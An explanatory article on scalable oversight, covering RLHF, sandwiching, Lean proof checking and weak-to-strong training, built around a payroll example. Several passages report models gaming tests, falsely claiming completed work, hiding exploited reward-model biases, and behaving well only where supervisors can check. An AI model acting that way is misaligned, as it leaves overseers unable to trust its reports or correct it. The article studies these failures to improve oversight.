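# Correcting errors in an AI model that is stronger than its supervisors

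## What it takes to correct a model, and where supervisors fall short

Developers correct large language models mainly through feedback. People, and increasingly other models, assess a model's outputs, and further training makes the kinds they approve of more frequent. Whoever gives this feedback is the model's supervisor. Feedback depends on the supervisor being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. When a model is better at a task than its supervisor, the supervisor may approve errors, reject correct work, or discover a mistake only after it has done damage. Such a model is a strong model, and the difference in ability is the capability gap. The gap is specific to the task. A model can write better programs than its supervisor and still misjudge what the supervisor needs a program for. Researchers call the problem of supervising strong models scalable oversight.

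### Training from feedback

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, before any supervisor judges it, by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not readily follow instructions, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI.

The usual next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the better one. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the main model towards higher scores. In outline, the algorithm maximises

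E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, E is the average over many prompts and answers, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the outputs of the two have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily drift counts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why the penalty is there: a reward model gives a score to any string of words, sensible or not, and too much training against it can produce nonsense with a high score.

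The penalty does not correct mistakes in the human verdicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the correctness of an answer from the rating a person gives it, and both from the reward that stands in for the rating during training. Only the reward drives the training, and for programs it can differ substantially from correctness. In a pilot study, the evaluators, who were students with Python experience, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs, so they would miss the faults in a program that handles ordinary cases but fails on unusual ones.

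That paper's main finding, that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people, is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not question the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

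### Four steps of correction

To correct an error, a supervisor has to notice that an output may be wrong, decide whether it is, turn that decision into a repair or a training signal, and confirm that the error is gone. For example, the owner of a haulage firm, who cannot read code, might have a model write a long payroll program that miscalculates overtime for shifts that run past midnight at the end of a month. The owner is a weak supervisor. An experienced programmer who could understand every line but has only one afternoon to review the program is slow rather than weak.

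The owner sees plausible totals on the payslips and has no reason to suspect an error. Reading the code would not help. The programmer would recognise the faulty line, but the afternoon available for the review would run out several thousand lines before it. Training the model on approval makes errors harder for both of them to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that such training concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For example, a model might write a test for covert misbehaviour and name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it.

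Supervisors may also need to notice an error before the model acts on it. If a payroll program sends money to the bank, a review of last month's payslips comes too late to stop a wrong payment. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to assess some of an agent's work while it is under way, because a wrong action may be costly or irreversible.

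Now a driver complains. The owner asks the model, which returns a fluent account of the overtime rules, but the owner cannot tell whether the account or the complaint is right. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes how raters may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow and mark up a wrong one that looks convincing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks what an overseer should do when a system appears to be misbehaving but the overseer struggles to evaluate the task at all. The programmer can settle the matter by tracing the calculation, though perhaps not before the wages are paid.

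Deciding also requires a standard, which the owner may never have supplied. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies non-experts who commission software from a model. It distinguishes a specification gap, where the user leaves out requirements, from a verification gap, where the user cannot efficiently check the result. If the owner never explained how the firm counts night shifts, the fault lies partly in the request.

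Suppose the owner does conclude that the payslip is wrong. Telling the model "This is wrong" doesn't show it where the fault is, and the model could satisfy that feedback by adding a special rule for the one driver who complained. A supervisor can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that most studies of oversight have measured whether judges accept or reject correctly, with far less attention to whether they found the real flaw. Their data sets score the two separately. One part consists of arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but fail to identify its actual errors.

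The programmer can write a precise correction, but only for a handful of cases. Training needs many more, so the developer uses a substitute that is easier to check, such as whether a program passes a few tests, and the model may learn to satisfy the substitute instead. The harm can extend beyond the task. The AI company Anthropic found that models that discovered ways to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere, a result that Golechha, Black and Bloom follow up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

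Confirmation is the step that a weak supervisor can most easily mistake for complete. The owner can rerun the disputed payslip and see that the figure is right, but cannot see whether the same fault remains in other months or whether the repair has broken holiday pay. If the supervisor corrected the model by training it, the model may have stopped making the error only where the supervisor looks. The programmer could find out by repeating the review, but by then the model may have rewritten half the program.

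More hours or more programmers would help with slowness. They would do little for the owner unless the extra hours were enough to learn programming, so the distinction is one of degree. The term "scalable oversight" first referred to slowness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for objectives that are impractical to evaluate often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. A person could judge the robot's work properly by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do so for every training example, and signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, are an imperfect guide. The paper proposes training in which the robot sees its true reward only on a small fraction of occasions and must learn which of the easily checked signals predict it.

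Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, redefined "scalable oversight" as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This newer sense has largely displaced the older one, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) even attributes it to the 2016 paper. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that scalable oversight protocols have made progress in limited scenarios, but it finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production.

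### Three kinds of error

The payroll example does not specify why the program was wrong, and the remedy depends on the reason. Saying that a model "knows" an answer is shorthand for saying that it is capable of answering correctly. Bowman and colleagues consider a model capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as a few worked examples or a modest amount of further training, makes it perform well.

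An error of ignorance occurs when no such intervention would work. For example, the overtime law may have changed after the model's training data ended. Disapproving of the model's answer will not teach it the new rule, and may only teach it to guess more persuasively. The model needs information from a document, a tool or examples with correct answers. Until it has that, the best it can do is admit that it does not know.

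A mistrained error occurs when a model has the right answer available but training has taught it to give a different one. Supervisors may have approved a simpler but wrong overtime rule often enough for the model to adopt it. Pretraining can have a similar effect. Ajeya Cotra observed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of medical text but still answered health questions like a random internet user.

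Training can also introduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) connects it to preference data that skew the reward and so change the model's behaviour. Sycophancy also makes it less reliable to check an answer by questioning the model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?", which carries no information, changed answers in 4–11% of cases. An owner who challenges a correct payslip may therefore get an incorrect one back. The remedy for mistrained errors is a better training signal, or a way of training in which the model's own knowledge overrides its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues argue that in the second approach the supervisor only has to elicit what the strong model already knows, not teach it anything.

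In a concealed error, the model has information that its output is wrong but presents it as right. It might fail to make the month-end calculation work, write code that just returns the value a test expects, and report the job as done. On coding tasks with no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed completion in 29% of samples, according to figures that the developers published in 2026 and Bowkis and colleagues quote. Burns and colleagues adopt a distinction between a truthful model, which reports what is true, and an honest one, which reports what it believes. A model that is wrong out of ignorance can still be honest, but one that conceals an error is not. More ratings from a supervisor who cannot see the concealment may reward it, so remedies have to give the model a reason to disclose errors or find evidence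 of them in its internal workings and records. Researchers practise these remedies on models deliberately built to conceal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released one that exploits biases in reward models and hides that it does so, based on an earlier system that four teams had investigated.

Ignorance, mistraining and concealment can all produce the same wrong payslip. A modest amount of training on correct answers can separate ignorance from mistraining, since a sharp improvement suggests that the knowledge was already there. This test requires correct answers known independently of both the supervisor and the model. It also cannot rule out concealment, because a concealing model might improve just as sharply.

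### Studying the problem before models surpass everyone

Measuring how well a correction method works also requires the ground truth, but researchers worry most about cases where nobody has it. Experimenters therefore choose tasks with known answers and withhold those answers from a deliberately weak supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find the best score it could reach. Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels is called weak-to-strong supervision. In their trials, the strong model typically scored between its supervisor's score and its own best. Experiments are quick because the design needs no human participants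 and works with any pair of models.

The experiment leaves out several features of the real problem. A future model will have been trained to predict what people write, so it may easily reproduce a human supervisor's errors, whereas the large models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small ones. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency. They also describe pretraining leakage, in which the large models' training text probably included human answers to similar questions. This could make the right answers easier to draw out than knowledge no human ever wrote down. Both differences would make the results look too good. The stand-in supervisor also only provides labels. Unlike the haulage owner, it cannot ask a question, request an explanation or revise its judgement.

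Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed, returns to human supervisors. The model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. The less able group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only assess the result at the end. In Cotra's first example, which is close to the payroll case, people who cannot code try to train a coding model as well as expert engineers would.

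Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set, drawn from specialist exams, tested supervisors who lacked knowledge. Participants scored 57% unaided, against an estimated 90% for experts. The second set tested supervisors who lacked time, since participants had only five minutes to consult stories of about 5,000 words. They scored 49% unaided, while readers without a time limit score about 94%. On both sets, people working with the assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone.

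The simplifications removed some of the difficulty. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they did not have to judge for themselves whether their method was reliable. The researchers dropped one participant from each group of five because these two outscored the model unaided, which shows that the capability gap depends on who is supervising. Zhou and colleagues later moved the design closer to practice with a task in which non-experts specify websites, but in their main trials another language model played the client. This brings back a weakness of the stand-in design, because a simulated client may not misunderstand things the way a real one does.

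Even full sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and it provides no direct evidence about a model that has surpassed them all. Bowkis and colleagues suggest partly getting around this by using research problems solved after the model's training data ended, so that later findings supply the answers. Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, warns of a different gap, which is that a model working covertly against its supervisors could recognise the subjects in which people can check it, behave well there and cause trouble elsewhere. He proposes a separate trial in which one team supplies models built to undermine a method and another team has to show that the method still works.

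Cotra restricted the proposal to fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice, where people can assess answers only by judgment. Go fell outside it because the rules determine who has won. That signal is enough to train a program on, however weak its human supervisors are at Go, even though programs play better than any human and choose moves that the best players might not recognise as good.

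## Errors that proofs and tests can catch

Go is one of many tasks whose results a weak supervisor can mark reliably, because checking an answer can take far less ability than finding it. The standard example is factoring, which means splitting a number into smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Someone who tries to factor 8,051 by testing the primes in order won't find one that divides it until the twenty-third, 83, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Even when the number has several hundred digits, a computer can do that multiplication in an instant, while finding the factors is so hard that much internet encryption has relied on it. A supervisor who doesn't know how to factor such a number can still catch every wrong pair of factors that a model proposes.

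Checking can be easier than solving for one answer but not for its opposite. In the 3-SAT problem, the solver assigns true or false to each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Anyone can check a proposed assignment by substituting it into the formula. If the model answers that no assignment works, the supervisor has nothing to substitute and needs some other kind of evidence.

How hard it must be to find a solution is partly conjecture. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that the hypothesis is false (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). In practice, finding a solution is still harder than checking one. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the main theorem tries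 every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### How a machine checks a proof

A formal proof can be evidence even for claims like "no setting exists". Most of the machine-checked AI proofs of 2026 use Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematics. First, somebody writes the statement in Lean, where every term has an exact definition, often from Mathlib, a library that experts have reviewed. The strong model then writes the proof. It can find one by any method, since Lean expands whatever it writes into a complete chain of elementary inferences. Finally, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, the kernel accepts an inference from "A" and "if A then B"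 to "B" if both are already in the chain, and otherwise rejects the proof.

*Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT (Subramanian, 2026), describes a design in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs. The kernel needs no mathematical insight to find an invalid step. The strong model then repairs the proof, and the kernel confirms that the new version is sound.

Proofs in ordinary prose lack the protection of a machine check. OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In October the company released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error.

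### What people still have to trust

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel works. People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and what they meant by it.

Lean's kernel had two faults in July 2026 that could make it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix an hour after the report, according to their account in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

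Adding a second checker, written independently by other people, is good protection against accidents if the two checkers have different faults, but weaker protection against a prover that searches for faults in both. One such checker, nanoda, did not share the Collatz bug, but the notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July report that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

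Axioms are easier to check. Lean proofs normally rely on three standard axioms, and an extra one hidden deep in the code could assert the conclusion. *SafeVerify* is one of several tools that guard against added axioms, and it also compares the submitted proof with the original specification.

Checking that a formal statement means what people intended is harder, because no program has access to what people meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because a false statement has no valid proof, but a mistake that leaves a statement true and provable, yet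 weaker than people think, is dangerous.

An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, the definitions that mattered took up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem from them.

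### The mathematics of 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture was among the results that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. It concerns lists of constraints, each of which links two variables so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that, once the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) to distinguish lists in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from lists in which almost none can. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this makes it NP-hard to approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than a standard method does.

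OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version. Aaronson wrote that at the time people appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards this one for years, found the paper unreadable without AI help. A basic claim about one component was scattered across the text, and Moshkovitz had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to piece it together. Lean's kernel could still check the argument without anyone understanding it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result in the release took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so reviewers who had to understand each proof before trusting it would have fallen far behind.

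People still had to check that the Lean statement matched the conjecture. If it had left out the condition that each value fixes the other, it would have stated a result that complexity theorists have known since the 1990s, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of that too. By mid-November nobody had systematically done such checks for many of the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

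In his Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who sees "with Lean proof" beside a title could easily assume that it did.

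A committee of physicists and mathematicians found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Theories of this type describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In the committee's view, a computer can determine whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

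Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed, went more smoothly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. This was quick because the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had reviewed it long before the proof existed.

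The other checks mostly required computing power. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes dozens of people compiling the code and all obtaining the same 61.6 GB proof file. Compiling it took around 100 GB of memory. Two separate tools confirmed that the file proved Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Nanoda accepted the file in just under 28 minutes, and another independent checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds. Alpöge had announced a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which is a stronger claim, but the certificate covers only the ordinary one.

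The same caution applies to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which OpenAI's latest papers disprove. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, whereas the papers say there are infinitely many.

### Tests

Most software comes with tests instead of a proof. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer, so it shows nothing directly about any other input. If a fault appears on a fraction p of inputs, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a fault appears on 1% of inputs, 100 tests miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it takes 299 tests to get that below 5%. If the fault appears on only one input in 10,000, 100 tests miss it 99% of the time. Wen and colleagues' student evaluators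 averaged 2.4 tests per program, which would miss the 1% fault about 98% of the time.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the program will meet in use. A skilled tester finds more errors by choosing awkward cases, such as a shift that runs past midnight on the last day of the month. Tests catch far fewer errors if the program's author knows them in advance and the program behaves differently on all other inputs.

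A proof can cover all inputs at once. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and got it through the test suite. The AI then proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and decompressing it returns the original. A program that never made files smaller could also have this property, so the theorem does not replace every test. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) apply proofs to cryptographic code already in production. Their tools translate the code from Rust into Lean, and AI provers then supply proofs for Lean's kernel to check. The proofs are about the translated code, so relying on them also requires trusting that the translation is accurate.

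Developers who train a model against tests reward whatever passes them. Suppose that on a set of hard tasks, 5% of a model's attempts solve the problem, while 20% pass some other way, such as by returning the values the tests expect. Four-fifths of the rewarded attempts are then cheats, so training reinforces cheating more than programming. As cheating spreads, the model also makes fewer honest attempts that training could reinforce. AI agents doing research have gamed their scoring similarly. Testing on fresh random inputs catches memorised answers but misses rare faults.

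Proof checkers are far harder to game because a memorised answer does not help. They can still be exploited, as the false Collatz disproof shows. If a model had produced that disproof in training, where the reward depended on whether the kernel accepted the proof, the exploit would have received the full reward.

### Fuzzy tasks and plain facts

Proofs and tests need somebody to specify in advance what counts as right. A fuzzy task has no such specification, and much real work is partly checkable and partly fuzzy. The kernel can check the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but not whether the paper explains it well. In the Yang–Mills case, the committee found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work, which a kernel can't check either. A proof could show that the haulage firm's payroll program follows a written overtime rule, but someone still has to judge whether the rule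 is what the firm meant. Developers hope that what models learn on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones, but separate evidence is needed to show that it does.

Plain facts have right answers, but no calculation will confirm that Paris is the capital of France. A model can still be better at recognising a fact than at producing it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) measured this difference by training eight open models, from four families, on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and then asking each model to supply the fact, to confirm a correct version and to reject a false one. Guessing scores 50% on the checking questions when half the candidates are false. If only one in ten is false, a model that always agrees scores 90%, so a useful checker has to score higher.

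All eight models learned to check the invented facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, their accuracy was well above chance at checking but close to zero at producing. The gap usually closed with enough exposure to the facts. Further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

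Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using real data from 2002 to 2024. Where the web contains little about an event, the models could neither state the result nor check it. With somewhat more coverage they could check the result but not state it, and with plenty they could do both. The models could do both for share prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, and they never fully reached this stage for winning lottery numbers.

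A supervising model might therefore catch factual errors in answers that it could not have written, and methods in which a model verifies its own answers rely on the same gap. But this kind of checking is much less reliable than checking a factorization by multiplying the factors. It draws on the same training text as the answers, so it can miss errors that are common in that text. Facts that change are a particular problem. When the researchers replaced one invented fact with another, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A supervising model that had learned the old overtime law and then the new one might approve payslips calculated under either.

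## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

When no proof checker or test suite can grade an answer, the training signal has to come from a supervisor's judgment, and a weak supervisor will sometimes be wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision trains the strong model on the weak supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. It relies on the model having learned most of the relevant knowledge in pretraining, so that flawed labels are enough to elicit it.

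### The procedure and its score

Experiments usually follow the design of Burns and colleagues, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor. Researchers train one copy of a strong model on the small model's labels and another copy on correct answers. They then test all three models on questions that none of them was trained on.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

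PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's score, "student" is the strong model's and "ceiling" is the copy's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the strong model reaches 81%, the PGR is (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21/30 = 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the strong model scores the same as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A strong model that scored 57% would have a PGR of −0.1.

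Small differences in the strong model's accuracy can change PGR a lot when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 84% and a ceiling at 93%, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.11.

### What the first experiments found

In 2023 Burns and colleagues ran this procedure on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of up to about ten million. The strong models almost always outscored their supervisors, but the share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

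Recovery was best on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions about topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Strong models recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest ones often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, recovery could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, a larger strong model recovered a smaller share of the gap on these puzzles.

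Results were worst for reward modelling, the part of RLHF that predicts people's preferences. Strong models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Burns and colleagues therefore concluded that plain training on human feedback might work badly for models that surpass people.

Part of the trouble was copying. A strong model that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The actual models agreed with their supervisors more often than that, so they had picked up some of the mistakes. To counter this, the researchers changed what the strong model trains towards. In place of the weak label alone, they used

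(1 − α) · weak label + α · own answer

where the weak label is the probability that the supervisor assigns to "yes", the own answer is the strong model's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much the own answer counts. Suppose that the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 0.3 while the strong model clearly favours "yes". With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and training now pushes towards "yes". On the language questions, with the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

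The same change made results slightly worse when the two models were close in size, and it did not help on every question set. It reinforces whatever the strong model is confident about, including its mistakes. On reward modelling, the researchers improved recovery by about 10–20% by first training the strong model to predict the text of chat conversations, with the human ratings removed. None of their methods worked on all three types of task.

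### Why a strong model can outscore its supervisor

Suppose a supervisor marks payslips as right or wrong and mislabels one in five. If the mistakes are random, nothing about a payslip predicts them. A model could reproduce them only by memorising individual payslips, which would not help with new ones. The rule that best fits the labels is the true overtime rule. A model that learns it will agree with 80% of the supervisor's labels and be right about every payslip.

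Now suppose that the supervisor mislabels every payslip that includes a night shift, which is a fifth of them, and labels the rest correctly. The true rule still agrees with 80% of the labels, but a rule that reverses the verdict on payslips with night shifts agrees with every label. Training will favour this second rule if the model can learn it easily, and collecting more labels of the same kind will only add to the evidence for it.

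What a model already knows can help it learn the correct answers rather than its supervisor's errors. If pretraining has formed a clear concept of a correct payslip, a small adjustment is enough to make the model use that concept, whereas the exception for night shifts takes extra learning. Burns and colleagues found some support for this account in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Training on the flawed weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. A linear classifier that read the answers from a pretrained model's activations was right 72% of the time. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct answers.

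If this explanation is right, weak labels should fail on a model with too little pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots did not outscore their supervisors, but later ones did, and the change was abrupt enough for the researchers to call it a phase transition.

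Their mathematical model also shows why the gains stop. It represents the true concept and the strong model's current concept as two directions in a space, a distance d apart. Once pretraining has brought the two close enough, the correct part of the training signal pulls the strong model towards the true concept with a strength of at least μd, where μ is a constant. The supervisor's consistent bias can push the other way with a strength of up to φ, so the theory guarantees progress only while d is larger than φ/μ. Halving the bias halves this limit, but adding more labels with the same bias does not change it.

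A strong model can sometimes learn things that its supervisor cannot. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) examines a case with two image networks. In the paper's illustration, a dog's face is easy to learn and its tail is hard. The supervisor can recognise only faces, so it guesses when a picture shows just a tail. But many pictures show both, and the supervisor labels these correctly because of the face. The strong network learns from these pictures that tails also indicate dogs. It then classifies the tail-only pictures correctly, even though half of the supervisor's labels for them are wrong.

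This correction happens early in training, if there is enough data. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the strong network fitted every label, its error rate rose again to roughly the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues had also seen language models begin to fit their supervisors' mistakes during the first pass through the training data. They got much better results by stopping at the best moment, but they used the ground truth to find it.

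### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it trained on. People who supervise a very capable model may not have that advantage, because they will have to judge work in unfamiliar areas. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs with 19 types of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the strong model trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor.

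One proposed method uses several supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. Training starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, and with equal weights. The method then alternates between adjusting the strong model to fit the weighted labels and adjusting the weights to fit the strong model. In most cases the best supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the method never had access to the correct answers. On unfamiliar data, the method beat the best alternative by 55% in image classification, 57% in text classification and 33% in training models to write text that fits people's preferences.

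The method works better when the supervisors make different errors. If all of them misread night shifts in the same way, the starting examples will already contain that error, and no choice of weights can remove it. The unlabelled data can also be skewed. For example, if nearly all the faulty payslips in a collection come from one depot, a model may learn to recognise the depot rather than the faults. To counter such misleading patterns, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a second round of training that uses only the examples about which the strong model is most confident.

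### Deciding which labels to trust

A developer can also try to find the bad labels before training on them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use weak labels only for questions that the strong model probably cannot answer. They first train the strong model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, using a separate set of questions with known answers. On the new task, if the model predicts a better than 80% chance that it is right, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise they train it on the weak label, after adjusting that label slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

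The supervisor was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the strong model was Qwen-14B. The three question sets covered science (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and everyday reasoning about a passage (CosmosQA).

| Question set | Supervisor | Plain weak labels | Selective training | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
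| BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Selective training gave the best result on all three sets, but it recovered less than half of the performance gap on two of them. The confidence method of Burns and colleagues made the strong model worse than its supervisor on BoolQ, with a PGR of −0.11. On that set, a better supervisor helped more than a better method. When Qwen-1.8B replaced GPT-2 as the supervisor, selective training reached PGRs of 0.71, 0.41 and 0.45 on the three sets.

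In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) filter out bad labels with a small network that uses the supervisor's activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The strong model then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. In the tests on general knowledge, 98% of the selected answers were correct, compared with 69% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

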